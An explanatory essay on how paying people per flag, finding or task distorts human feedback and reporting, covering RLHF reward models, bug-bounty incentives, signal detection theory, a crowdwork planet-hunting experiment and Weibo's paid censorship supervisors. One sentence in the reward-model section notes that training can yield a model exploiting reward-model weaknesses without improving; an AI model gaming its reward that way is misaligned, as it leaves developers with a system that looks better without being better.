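# How paying people per flag or per finding distorts human feedback on AI systems

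## How pay per report changes what people report

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge what those systems produce. Some read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Others look through outputs and mark, or flag, the ones that are harmful or wrong. Testers and outside researchers also do red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to learn its weaknesses. They report each flaw they discover as a finding, in which they describe the flaw and usually claim a level of severity for it.

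Companies often pay for this work per task or per finding. Under pay per task, a worker gets a fixed sum for each item, whatever the verdict. Under pay per finding, earnings rise with the number of flags or findings. The best-known form is the bug bounty, a standing offer of money for reports of flaws. Neither method pays directly for an accurate account of how the system behaves, which affects how hard people look and what they choose to report.

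### From judgements to a reward model

Human feedback reaches a model most directly through comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then generate several answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. In one of their examples, the question is who the South African president is. The rater preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a recent source over one that read "Jacob Zuma".

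From many such pairs the developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They fit the scores r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means A should win about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. They need the penalty because the scores only approximate what people want. Without it, training can produce a model that exploits weaknesses in the reward model without getting better at the task.

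Careless rating harms this process in two ways. First, random choices blur the difference between answers. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A four times out of five, but hurried raters choose at random in three comparisons out of ten. A then wins 71% of the time instead of 80%, and the fitted gap between the scores shrinks by about a third, though A still scores higher. Second, hurried raters may share a habit, which does more damage because the reward model learns it as if it were a preference. If they tend to pick the longer answer, length raises the score and the trained model grows wordy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends checking for this and penalizing length when its correlation with the score exceeds 0.3.

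The same handbook gives figures of three people per pair, $2 to $5 per comparison, and a final set of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. AI judges cost about a tenth as much, but the process still involves people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human-verified labels to guide AI judges in building 26 million preference pairs, so one human error could affect many pairs. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers keep updating the preference data and reward models in production, so a bad pay rule can do harm more than once.

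Developers can use flagged outputs as training labels for a filter, or as examples of what a model should avoid. Findings go to staff for triage, which means checking them, sorting them and often rejecting them. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) divides the ordinary bounty process into four stages: a researcher submits a report, a reviewer decides whether it is legitimate, the vendor fixes the problem, and the vendor pays. The bounty depends on the problem's severity, and a report that is invalid, out of scope or trivial earns nothing.

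### When a report is worth sending

Suppose a person has noticed something that may be a flaw and is deciding whether to report it. An accepted report earns a reward B. A rejected one costs a penalty L, perhaps a lost deposit or some damage to the person's standing. Producing the report costs c in time and effort whatever becomes of it, and q is the probability that the recipient accepts it. The expected gain from reporting is

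qB − (1 − q)L − c,

which is above zero when

q > (c + L) / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold, which is how likely acceptance must seem before a report is worth sending. It leaves out the time already spent looking, because that time is gone whether or not the person reports. The formula assumes someone who cares only about money and does not mind risk, so it describes the incentive people face more than what they actually do.

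Suppose a bounty pays $500, a report costs $50 to produce and rejection carries no penalty. Submitting a report then breaks even when its chance of acceptance is 50/500, or 10%. If the cost falls to $1, that threshold falls to 0.2%. A person could send 500 doubtful reports, see one accepted and break even, while the recipient would have to triage all 500. A $50 penalty for rejection would raise the threshold to 51/550, or about 9%. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) points out that AI tools have already made flaws cheaper to look for and low-quality submissions more common.

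The threshold applies to the weakest report worth sending. The average report will usually be better, because some people have strong evidence. But if the payer rewards every flag, valid or not, q drops out of the calculation. Each flag then earns B − c, so anyone who can produce a flag for less than its price gains by flagging everything.

A similar calculation shows when it pays to check a suspicion before sending it. Checking spares the reporter the cost and penalty of a report that would have failed, so for a report already above the threshold it is worth at most (1 − q)(c + L). For a suspicion with a 30% chance of acceptance, the figures are these:

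| Cost of a report | Penalty for rejection | Reporting threshold | Most that checking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | none | 10% | $35 |
| $1 | none | 0.2% | $0.70 |
| $1 | $50 | about 9% | $35.70 |

Cheap reports therefore do more than let weak suspicions through. They also remove the reason to find out whether a suspicion is weak.

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) presents a formal model in which hackers divide their time between discovering possible flaws and validating them. The organisation pays for each valid report, charges nothing for an invalid one and bears the cost of processing both. Validation therefore only takes up the hacker's time, and the hacker does best by skipping it entirely. Early industry figures are consistent with this result, though they cannot isolate the cause. According to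 figures cited in the paper, the platform Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes invalid between January 2013 and June 2015, and its competitor HackerOne reported an invalid rate of 54% before it began to act on the problem.

All of this turns on q, and q is the chance of acceptance, which can differ a good deal from the chance that the report is true. Let p be the probability that the flaw is real, a the probability that the checker accepts a real flaw, and f the probability that the checker accepts a false one. Then

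q = pa + (1 − p)f.

Suppose a reporter suspects a flaw that has a 20% chance of being real, and the checker accepts 90% of real flaws and 5% of false ones. The report then has a 22% chance of being accepted. If confident prose and an impressive-looking demonstration raise the acceptance rate for false flaws to 30%, the report's chance rises to 42%. At a bounty of $500, the polish is worth an average of $100 to the reporter, though the flaw is no more likely to be real. Pay per report can also discourage people from reporting real flaws. A researcher who is 90% sure of a subtle flaw, but expects the checker to accept only one such report in twenty, would expect to earn $25 on average and does better to stay quiet when a report costs $50.

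The confirmation rate, the share of submitted reports that the recipient accepts, is an imperfect measure of quality because it reflects the checker's mistakes as well as the reporters'.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Precision and recall measure how good a set of reports is. Precision is the share of reports that are true, and recall is the share of real problems that someone reports. Both depend on skill and care, but precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that have the problem.

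In a hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs, 200 are bad, a base rate of 2%. A strict reviewer catches 70% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. A looser reviewer catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%.

| | Strict reviewer | Loose reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 140 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 98 of 9,800 | 490 of 9,800 |
| All flags | 238 | 650 |
| Precision | about 59% | about 25% |

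Three quarters of the loose reviewer's flags are wrong, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, because there are 49 sound outputs for every bad one. The extra 412 flags include 20 more bad outputs. If 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs had been bad, 80% of the loose reviewer's flags would have been right at the same error rates. A company that tests its reviewers on a sample with many bad outputs can therefore greatly overestimate how well they will do on ordinary traffic.

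At a dollar per flag, the strict reviewer earns $238 and the loose one $650. Paying only for correct flags narrows the gap, but the loose reviewer still earns more, $160 to $140. Deducting a little over five cents for each wrong flag would make the strict reviewer the higher earner, but someone would have to pay to check which flags are wrong.

Whether the loose reviewer is worse for the company depends on how much harm a missed output does. Catching 20 additional dangerous answers may well justify 392 more false alarms. But a pay rule makes this trade-off depend on the reviewer's earnings, which may be unrelated to the harm a miss would do.

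### How payoffs move a criterion

Psychologists have a standard framework for judgements of this kind, signal detection theory. It treats the evidence in front of a person as noisy, and supposes that the person says "yes, it is there" once the evidence passes some level, the criterion. The criterion is separate from sensitivity, which is the person's ability to tell the two kinds of item apart. With H for the hit rate (the same quantity as recall), F for the false-alarm rate and z for the function that converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, the usual measures are

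sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

A reviewer with a lower criterion says yes more readily. The strict reviewer above has a d′ of about 2.85 and a criterion of 0.90, while the loose reviewer has a d′ of about 2.49 and a criterion of 0.40. So the loose reviewer demands less evidence and is also worse at telling bad outputs from sound ones. If only the criterion had changed, a 5% false-alarm rate would have come with a recall of about 89%, not 80%. An employer who knows both error rates can begin to separate reviewers who flag too readily from reviewers who do not look properly.

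The criterion is flexible, and people can adjust it to the payoffs of hits and false alarms, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes. The best place for it follows from a formula that appears, for instance, in *Combining the unequal variance signal detection model with the health belief model*, a paper on medical decisions by tinnitus patients. A person should say yes when the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the problem exists than if it does not, exceeds

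In signal detection theory, a rater maximizes expected payoff by reporting a problem when the evidence is more likely with the problem present than with it absent by a factor of at least (odds against the problem) × (benefit of a correct no + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss).

Someone paid per finding earns nothing by staying silent, whether or not there is a flaw, so the benefit of a correct no and the cost of a miss are both zero. If the checker never errs, reporting pays when the likelihood ratio of the evidence (its probability if there is a flaw divided by its probability if there is none) exceeds the prior odds against a flaw multiplied by (c + L)/(B − c), where c is the cost of making a report, L is the penalty for a false one and B is the bounty. This is the reporting threshold in another form. With a base rate of 2%, a $500 bounty and no penalty, a report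 that costs $50 to make needs a ratio of at least 5.4. A report that costs $1 needs a ratio of only 0.1, so reporting pays even when the evidence is ten times as probable without a flaw as with one.

Real people move in the predicted direction, but much less than predicted. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people pairs of squares filled with dots and asked which square held more. On some trials, a correct answer earned three points for one side and one point for the other, and points counted towards a cash bonus. The median criterion moved 0.19 to 0.30 towards the better-paid answer, although a shift of about 0.7 would have earned the most. When participants instead heard that one side was three times as likely to be correct, they shifted by 0.55 to 0.75. They got no feedback on individual answers,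 and the session lasted about an hour. People who file reports for a living and learn the verdict on each one can much more easily discover which threshold pays best, so the laboratory figure is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect among professionals.

Instructions can also shift a criterion. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, participants had an average criterion of −0.13 when the instructions stressed detection and 0.73 when they were told to avoid false alarms, with similar sensitivity under both sets of instructions. The wording of a rater's guidelines may therefore matter as much as a modest change in pay per report.

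Research on rare targets offers an argument for paying for findings. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for something, such as a weapon in a baggage scan, that was either common or rare. When targets were rare, people were much less ready to report one (a standardised difference of 1.80, very large for psychology), with no clear change in sensitivity. Comparing small and large studies suggests that the true difference is somewhat lower. Caruso and colleagues distinguish the threshold for calling an item a target from the quitting threshold, which is how long a person searches before giving up. If bad outputs are rare, reviewers on a flat wage may well report too few of them, and a reward for finding them could correct the bias.

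The evidence that pay per report changes what people report is mixed. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) ran online experiments with 36 people each and found that larger rewards for the rarer targets led to fewer misses and faster responses than equal rewards did. Rarity still had a stronger influence than reward, and they note that earlier studies had conflicting results.

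### Work that the pay rule leaves out

Signal detection theory deals with a single decision, but a reviewer's job contains many, and a pay rule usually covers only a few of them. Incentive pay motivates work, but it also affects how people divide their attention among the parts of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave economists the standard treatment of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Similarly, piece rates in a factory can raise volume at the expense of quality that nobody measures.

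Their example is a home contractor who divides time between finishing on schedule, which can be measured, and attention to detail, which can't. An hour of either takes the same effort, and the job is worthless if detail gets no time. Any bonus for finishing on schedule, however small, means an hour spent on that pays more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor neglects detail entirely. A fixed wage is therefore best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

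This result depends on strong assumptions. One is that people will willingly do a fair amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. That is plausible for a salaried reviewer with colleagues, but much less so for an anonymous worker on an online platform, who may have no reason to do more than the minimum. Another is that the two activities compete for time. If looking for easy flaws teaches a tester how a system works, and so makes the hard ones easier to find, a stronger incentive is better under Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations. Their argument applies most strongly where the employer can count reports but cannot observe how much care went into them.

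Four distortions follow from these incentives, and they call for different remedies.

One effect is that people search less thoroughly. Under pay per task, a reviewer who spends two minutes on an item instead of ten earns five times as much an hour, and an item nobody has read properly looks the same in the records as one with no problems. Under pay per finding, the total amount of searching may rise, but people have little reason to keep examining an item once they have enough to file a report, or when they are finding nothing.

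In the formula, pay per report lowers people's threshold for reporting, so they send reports they think are probably wrong. Recall may rise a little, but precision falls, and whoever does the triage has more work.

People inflate the severity of a problem when the reward depends on how bad it is. If a medium flaw pays $500, a critical one pays $5,000, and the recipient corrects exaggerated ratings without penalty, then a 5% chance that the recipient believes the higher rating adds $225 to the expected payment. The flaw itself can be real, so counting valid and invalid reports will not detect the exaggeration.

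Pay per report also shifts effort towards flaws that are easy to find. A deep flaw that takes 40 hours to work out, with an even chance of a $2,000 reward, pays an expected $25 an hour. A shallow one that takes an hour, with a one-in-five chance of $200, pays an expected $40. A sensible researcher chooses the shallow one, even if the deep flaw could do a hundred times the damage. Precision can stay high despite this shift, because every shallow report may be true.

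## An experiment that paid people per planet signal marked

Ordinary records are a poor guide to how pay affects reviewers, because nobody knows how many real problems the reviewers missed. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, avoided this problem by using a task from astronomy, where researchers can plant signals and check who finds them. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them all the same work. They paid some for each signal they marked, some for each graph they looked at, and some for each minute they spent.

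### Looking for dips in starlight

The task came from Planet Hunters, a project that began enlisting volunteers in December 2010 to look for planets around distant stars. The Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of more than 160,000 stars about every half hour. When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks some of the light, and the graph of the star's brightness dips for a few hours or longer. To a distant observer, Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1%, and Earth would dim it by only 0.01%. Stars also vary in brightness on their own, and the telescope's readings contain errors, so even a careful person will miss some dips and mark others that are not there.

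Each graph covered about 35 days. Workers could zoom in, and they drew a box around anything that looked like a dip. Mao and colleagues chose 1,000 graphs that volunteers had already examined. In 250 of them, astronomers had inserted up to six simulated dips into real Kepler data. The other 750 contained no known planets. A box counted as correct if its centre lay inside a dip. The researchers measured difficulty by dividing the noise, meaning the typical jump between neighbouring points, by the depth of the dip. At 0.2, the easiest level, the dip is five times as deep as the noise, and at 1.0 it is no deeper than the noise.

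Pay per mark was a pure form of pay per finding, because every box earned money even if it was wrong. Pay per graph was ordinary pay per task, and the third group earned 8 cents a minute. The researchers assigned workers to these rules at random, and a banner at the top of the screen showed the rule and the worker's earnings so far.

Each payment rule gave workers an obvious way to cheat, so the researchers set limits. Workers had to stay on a graph for at least five seconds, so nobody paid per graph could click through hundreds in a few minutes. They could draw at most eight boxes on a graph, because otherwise a worker paid per mark could have earned any amount from a single graph. The session ended after three minutes of inactivity, so workers paid by time couldn't collect money while they were away. Each person could take part only once, for at most an hour or 200 graphs.

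### A pilot that paid too well

The comparison would be fair only if the three rules paid roughly the same per hour. The researchers therefore used the volunteers' speed and the number of dips they had marked to set rates at which someone who behaved like a volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour under any of the rules. The rates were 4.53 cents per mark or 5.57 cents per graph.

In a pilot with just over 200 people, workers paid per mark drew 1.96 boxes per graph, compared with 1.25 for the volunteers. They also worked faster, and earned an average of $10.99 an hour. Workers paid per graph averaged $8.06 an hour, while pay by time stayed at $4.80. Some people made more than $30 an hour. On workers' forums, people compared their earnings and wondered why some had found the task so lucrative.

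Because wages were so uneven, any difference in care might have come from the hourly pay rather than the payment rule. Workers who had read about the high earnings but earned much less might also have done worse work out of disappointment. For the second round, Mao and colleagues cut the rates to 1.97 cents per mark and 3.31 cents per graph, recruited only new workers and asked them not to discuss the task. Based on earlier research, they assumed that lower rates would hardly change how people treated each graph.

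That assumption held up well. The pay per mark fell by more than half, yet people paid this way still drew 1.90 boxes per graph. The rounds used different workers, who were not randomly assigned, but the small change in the number of boxes suggests that being paid per mark mattered much more than the amount.

### Too many marks, or too few

In the second round, 356 workers examined more than 17,000 graphs.

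| Pay rule | Workers | Average hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per mark | 118 | $4.80 | 28 | 1.897 | 0.635 | 0.485 |
| Per graph | 121 | $5.58 | 21 | 1.384 | 0.660 | 0.454 |
| Per minute | 117 | $4.80 | 35 | 1.348 | 0.713 | 0.497 |
| Unpaid volunteers | – | – | about 50 | 1.250 | 0.656 | 0.518 |

Workers paid per mark had the lowest precision, with more than a third of their boxes wrong. Those paid per graph hurried and missed 55% of the dips, which gave them the lowest recall. Those paid by time had better precision and recall than either group, but took longer.

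Workers paid per mark drew 41% more boxes per graph than workers paid by time, but found slightly fewer of the dips. They also spent about a fifth less time on each graph. The most likely explanation is that they marked dips more readily but looked for them less closely, and the two effects on recall roughly cancelled out. A lower threshold for marking would, by itself, have been expected to increase the number of dips found along with the false alarms. Workers paid by time were inactive for 15% of the session, compared with 10% for those paid per mark, which explains only part of the difference in speed.

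The published averages also indicate that most of the extra boxes landed on graphs with nothing to find. If the precision figures covered every box, workers paid per mark would have drawn 1.20 correct boxes per graph and workers paid by time 0.96. Pay per mark would then have had clearly higher recall, and it did not. The precision figures therefore almost certainly cover only the graphs with simulated dips and leave out the 750 empty ones. On graphs with dips, recall divided by precision gives the number of boxes drawn for each dip present, which is 0.76 under pay per mark and 0.70 under pay by time. Workers paid per mark thus drew only about 10% more boxes on those graphs, compared with 41% more over all graphs.

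This makes pay per mark look worse than it does in the table. Suppose the 250 graphs with dips had an average of three dips each, and workers saw the two kinds of graph in proportion to their numbers. Precision over the whole set would then have been about 19% under pay per mark and 28% under pay by time. Much of this low precision is due to the low base rate, as were the loose reviewer's false alarms in the earlier example.

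Pay per mark's one advantage was on the most difficult dips, where its workers and the volunteers had the best recall and workers paid per graph had by far the worst. On easy dips, workers paid by time had by far the best recall. Paying for each mark apparently led people to report faint signals that others left unmarked, but pay by time had better precision than pay per mark at every level of difficulty.

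Careful work also cost more. At the rates in the second round, a graph cost about 3.3 cents under pay per graph, 3.7 cents under pay per mark and 4.6 cents under pay by time. Pay per graph therefore yielded roughly a quarter more dips per dollar than pay by time, despite its lower recall. Hurried reviews may be good value if several people look at each item, because one person often catches what another missed. Extra reviewers would help less with the false marks under pay per mark if the same incentive leads all of them to see a dip in the same ambiguous wobble.

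### Seeing more without lying

Workers could have exploited pay per mark far more than they did. In the second round, someone who drew eight boxes on every graph and spent 20 seconds on each graph would have made about $28 an hour. The average worker drew fewer than two and made $4.80. As in the dot-counting experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people shifted toward what paid more, but by much less than would have maximized their pay.

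Mao and colleagues had expected some restraint of this sort. They suggested that people paid per mark may subconsciously "see" more dips in an ambiguous signal without being openly dishonest. Mao (2015) included the same experiment in a doctoral dissertation, *Experimental Studies of Human Behavior in Social Computing Systems*, and concluded that different incentives at the same wage can "implicitly invoke different biases".

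The idea is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it, because workers draw the same box whether they are sincerely mistaken or deliberately marking a false signal. One test would be to ask workers afterwards to bet on their own marks. Those who believed they saw a dip should be willing to bet, unlike those who were padding their earnings. The answer matters to an employer because the threat of audits may deter padding but will do little about mistakes that workers don't know they are making.

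The exit survey offers some evidence that workers acted in good faith. Mao and colleagues sorted 317 reasons for stopping, and 67 of them, about a fifth, were worries about quality. Only six were that the worker had reached a target for time or money. One worker wrote that they were unsure of doing a good job and did not want the work rejected. On Mechanical Turk, as *Ethics and Tactics* explains, the person who posts a task can reject the work, pay nothing and still keep it. The site records how often each worker is rejected, and other people who post tasks use that record to decide whom to admit. Some workers therefore did only a little work for an unfamiliar employer, to see whether it would be accepted, while others did not want to hand in something bad.

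Although none of the pay rules depended on accuracy, many workers believed that errors could hurt them. That belief acts as a penalty for rejection in the formula for the reporting threshold, and it probably reduced the number of false marks. Mao and colleagues warned that some of the same people might do poor work for an employer with loose controls or low standards. The experiment may therefore understate the distortion among reviewers who have no reputation to lose.

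The experiment may also understate what people learn to do over time. Nobody worked for more than an hour, and the median session lasted nine minutes under pay per mark and 18 minutes under pay by time.

### Volunteers and paid workers

The unpaid volunteers had the highest recall and made the fewest marks. Their precision was middling overall, but it fell more slowly as the dips got harder. They were less precise than workers paid per graph or by time on the easiest dips, and more precise than workers paid per graph or per mark on the hardest. Mao and colleagues describe the volunteers as a mixture of people who visit once and devoted amateurs, some of whom write their own software to analyse the data. That mixture could explain both the careless errors on easy graphs and the skill on hard ones. The paid workers performed nearly as well as the volunteers after only a short tutorial.

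This comparison is much weaker than the one between the pay rules. The researchers did not randomly assign people to volunteer or work for pay. The volunteers used a different drawing tool and had a different tutorial, and some answered additional questions, so their 50 seconds per graph may include time spent on other work. The researchers had also used the volunteers' results to remove especially confusing graphs from the set, which may have made the volunteers look better than they were.

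Who takes part can matter as much as what they are paid. *Research as Leisure* describes a field experiment on the world's largest platform for volunteer science, in which some people read messages that stressed the value of their contribution. Fewer of them took part, but the quality of contributions rose, perhaps because the messages attracted people who suited the task. Pay per mark could also affect who takes part, but attract the wrong people, if those quickest to see a problem in anything earn the most from it. The planet experiment could not detect this, because workers learned how they would be paid only after accepting the task.

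### How much to pay, and for what

Two experiments by Mason and Watts (2009) suggest that raising the rate in response to poor work may only produce more of it. In one, people put jumbled pictures from traffic cameras back in order. The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, a report on a talk by Duncan Watts, describes how the amount of work people agreed to do rose linearly with pay across three levels. Higher pay had no measurable effect on accuracy, so people who were doing badly did more bad work.

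Accounts of this experiment disagree about whether pay depended on accuracy. The Penn Gazette mentions a bonus for more accurate work, whereas Mao and colleagues describe a fixed payment for each completed task. If the payment was fixed, the result is expected, since a higher rate raised the pay for each task but didn't reward accuracy. Workers' ideas of fair pay may also have affected the result, because a raise may do little for morale if expectations rise with it. In a survey after the task, people who had earned more named a higher sum as appropriate, and people at every pay level thought they deserved more than they got.

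Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) also found that higher pay brought more work but not better work, according to Mao and colleagues. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) found that the level of pay by itself made no difference to quality, but that quality rose when they increased the rate during a session and fell when they cut it. Their payments depended on performance, so the result may not apply to a flat fee per item.

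Mason and Watts also varied the form of pay in their other task, which was to find words hidden in a jumble of letters. One group earned money for each item of work and another only after completing a whole bundle, and the people with the quota put in more effort. They had a reason to continue when the next word was hard to find, while those on a piece rate could stop at any point and keep what they had earned. This is only partly encouraging for reviewers, because a letter puzzle does contain words and anyone can check them. Reviewers with a quota of harmful outputs would be under pressure to find the last few even if they didn't exist.

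No one seems to have directly replicated the planet experiment. Later research has more often varied the amount of pay or rewarded accuracy. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that this can help where extra effort improves the work. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments Using Crowdsourced Online Samples* points out that in all the studies where higher pay improved work, the employer could check the answers. The planet result therefore rests on one ambiguous visual task and should not be used to predict exact error rates elsewhere.

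The best-known success for piece rates comes from a job where mistakes are easy to see. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its installers from an hourly wage to about $20 for each piece of glass, with a guaranteed minimum of around $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) found that output per worker rose by 36%. Individual installers fitted about 20% more than before, and much of the rest of the increase came from changes in who stayed and who joined. The final version of the paper (Lazear, 2000) put the total increase at 44%.

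Safelite penalized installers for faulty work. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon afterwards, and the company knew who had fitted it. That installer had to pay for the new glass and replace the windscreen unpaid before taking on any more paid work. When a customer reported a defect, Safelite could also assign the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen colleague in the same shop. The other installers knew whose mistakes they were correcting, and pressed anyone who made too many to improve or leave.

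A company that pays for flags could copy part of this by checking a sample of them and charging people for the false ones, though the checkers might disagree about ambiguous items. It would also need to search unflagged items, because customers can't bring back a harmful answer that a reviewer missed, as they can a windscreen that an installer cracked.

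## Weibo's supervisors, paid by the number of posts reported

In September 2017, Weibo, a Chinese platform for short public posts, began paying some of its users to report other users' posts. It paid only for reports that its staff accepted. Such checks keep people careful only if the checker is willing to reject some reports, and Weibo may not have been, because the government was pressing it to delete more posts.

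Two days before Weibo announced the scheme, the Beijing office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, fined it for leaving banned content online. Global Voices' *China's Sina Weibo Hires 1,000 Supervisors to Censor ‘Harmful Content'* describes the fine as the heaviest the law allowed, which was 500,000 yuan (about $76,000). Fortune's *China’s Weibo Will Reward Censors With Free Apple iPhones* (2017) reported that the authorities were tightening censorship ahead of a major Communist Party congress due the following month.

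Weibo advertised for 1,000 "Weibo supervisors" to look for pornographic, illegal and harmful posts in their spare time. Applicants needed an account at least a year old and a credit score of at least 80, according to a translation of the notice by China Media Project. Every user starts with 80 points and loses points for breaking the rules.

According to Sixth Tone's *Weibo Recruits Online Porn Police*, a supervisor who made at least 200 valid reports in a month received 200 yuan ($30) in online credit, and the ten best performers could win prizes such as iPhones and laptops. Weibo could drop anyone who made three invalid reports. If it enforced that rule strictly, a supervisor who made 200 valid reports could make only two invalid ones without being dropped. Weibo's notice did not define "harmful".

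### From a report to a deletion

Weibo did not reply when Quartz asked what happened after a supervisor filed a report, so most of what outsiders know comes from the notices sent to people whose posts had disappeared. According to these notices, a company administrator reviewed the report, deleted the post if necessary and told its author, who could appeal. One user who collected the notices concluded that a review required reports from ten ordinary users or one supervisor.

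If that is right, the scheme removed a useful filter. Ten separate complaints are some evidence that a post bothers more than one oversensitive person. But a supervisor's report went to staff without a second opinion, even though the supervisor had a financial reason to make it.

Within little more than a week, users were complaining that supervisors had reported ordinary photographs of women as pornographic. One wrote that users were losing two points for each selfie or picture of legs, waists or swimwear, and that some women had dropped from 80 points to 40 in a few days. A drop of that size takes 20 successful reports. Once a woman's score fell below 40, nobody could share her posts or follow her.

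The same user calculated that supervisors earned about one yuan per report, and contrasted this with a swimwear photo shoot that had cost at least 1,000 yuan. One yuan is the average only for someone who exactly meets the quota. A supervisor with 150 valid reports near the end of the month would earn nothing without 50 more, so those 50 are worth four yuan each. Mason and Watts found that quotas drew more effort than piece rates in word puzzles, but on Weibo the extra effort could go into finding reasons to report harmless posts, such as holiday photographs.

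These complaints came from people who disliked the scheme, and nobody counted how many such photographs supervisors reported before and after it began. Weibo's standards may also have changed in the same weeks. Sixth Tone cites a state news report that a 40-day campaign in August and September removed 20 million vulgar and pornographic messages from Chinese social media.

### What one more report was worth

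Weibo expanded its team of supervisors to 2,000 in 2018. In August 2021, users read through the posts of a supervisor named Ji Haoyang and found that supervisors had to file at least 500 reports a month and have 90% of them upheld, according to Global Voices' *Chinese netizens identify the Weibo supervisor system*. Weibo confirmed in its explanation of the scheme that anyone who missed the minimum target had to leave.

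According to Weibo's monthly report for July 2021, 840 active supervisors filed an average of 4,472 reports each. The top supervisor won 5,000 yuan (about $773), the next four won 4,000 each, the next five 3,000 and the next ten 2,000. Those who met the quota but finished outside the top 100 got 200 yuan.

| Supervisor | Reports in a month | Cash | Cash per report | Origin of the number of reports |
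|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2017 quota | 200 | 200 yuan | 1.00 yuan | Weibo's terms |
| At the 2021 quota | 500 | 200 yuan | 0.40 yuan | Users' reading of Ji's posts |
| At the July 2021 average, outside the top 100 | 4,472 | 200 yuan | 0.045 yuan | Weibo's monthly report |
| First place, July 2021 | about 22,000 | 5,000 yuan | 0.23 yuan | A user's estimate |

The last row is the least certain because it is a Weibo user's estimate of how many reports the winner filed, which assumes that the numbers of reports followed a normal distribution. The estimate is about 70 reports an hour for ten hours a day, or one every 51 seconds. If a few enthusiasts filed far more than everyone else, as often happens in online communities, that assumption is wrong and the true figure could be higher.

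The subsidy gave supervisors no reason to file more than 500 reports, but the prizes did. Suppose a supervisor in 11th place trails the one in tenth by 300 reports. Moving up to tenth raises the prize from 2,000 yuan to 3,000, so each extra report is worth about 3.30 yuan, eight times the average pay per report at the quota. But the supervisor in tenth can also file 300 more. The two then finish in the same order, and Weibo gets 600 more reports at no extra cost.

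Paying by rank is therefore a cheap way to get many reports. Even if Weibo gave everyone ranked 21st to 100th as much as the person in 20th, the scheme would have cost at most 364,000 yuan in cash that month, less than 0.10 yuan per report. Supervisors also have no fixed point at which to stop, because the number of reports they need depends on how many the others file.

Prizes probably explain only part of the volume of reports. A few very active supervisors may have pulled up the average, and most supervisors had little chance of winning a prize. At a minute per report, someone who filed 4,472 reports for the basic 200 yuan would have earned less than three yuan an hour. Supervisors also got verified accounts, which made their own posts more visible, and some may have enjoyed the work or believed in it.

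### A report about a death

Ji's posts drew attention because he boasted on 26 August 2021 that he had successfully reported a user called Tomo Jiangjiang for lying about her mother's death. She had written that her mother developed a rash five days after a first dose of a Covid vaccine in March and died at the end of June. Ji called this a scam to win sympathy. He cited a police source who said the mother was alive and at work, and claimed that the daughter was in detention and her account suspended.

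The daughter opened a new account and posted the death certificate and cremation papers. Within two hours Ji apologised, explaining that he and the police had mixed up a phone number, but he still insisted the report was justified. The documents showed that his central accusation was false and that he had made it with far more confidence than his evidence allowed, though they did not show that the vaccine had caused the death.

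Users blamed the quota because Ji had written of pressure at work since April. The quota may have played a part, but Ji defended himself by accusing people of using the vaccine to slander the country, which suggests a political motive as well. Weibo expelled him and banned his account the same day, saying he had posted disinformation and damaged the supervisors' reputation. It did not mention accepting a false report. If Weibo had suspended the daughter's account because of his report, as Ji claimed, that report would have counted towards his 90%.

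### What the 90% rule measured

The rule set a minimum confirmation rate, so how accurate supervisors had to be depended on how many false reports Weibo accepted. Suppose staff accept 98% of correct reports and 5% of false ones. A supervisor must then be right about 91% of the time to have 90% of reports upheld. If staff accept 85% of false reports, being right about 38% of the time is enough. If they accept 90% of false reports, a supervisor could reach the same rate by reporting posts at random.

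Weibo had good reason to be lenient about which reports it accepted, because leaving up a banned post could bring another fine, while deleting a harmless one mostly brought complaints from its author. It was also under this pressure before the scheme began. In *Read and delete*, published by the Committee to Protect Journalists, a former Weibo censor recalls that the censorship department hired faster and worked more closely with the government after a rail crash in 2011.

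The July figures do not show how many reports Weibo rejected. An average of 4,472 reports from each of 840 supervisors comes to 3.76 million, and Weibo credited supervisors with the deletion of 3.74 million pornographic and illegal posts. If the two totals cover the same reports, either Weibo accepted more than 99% of them or the average already excluded rejected reports.

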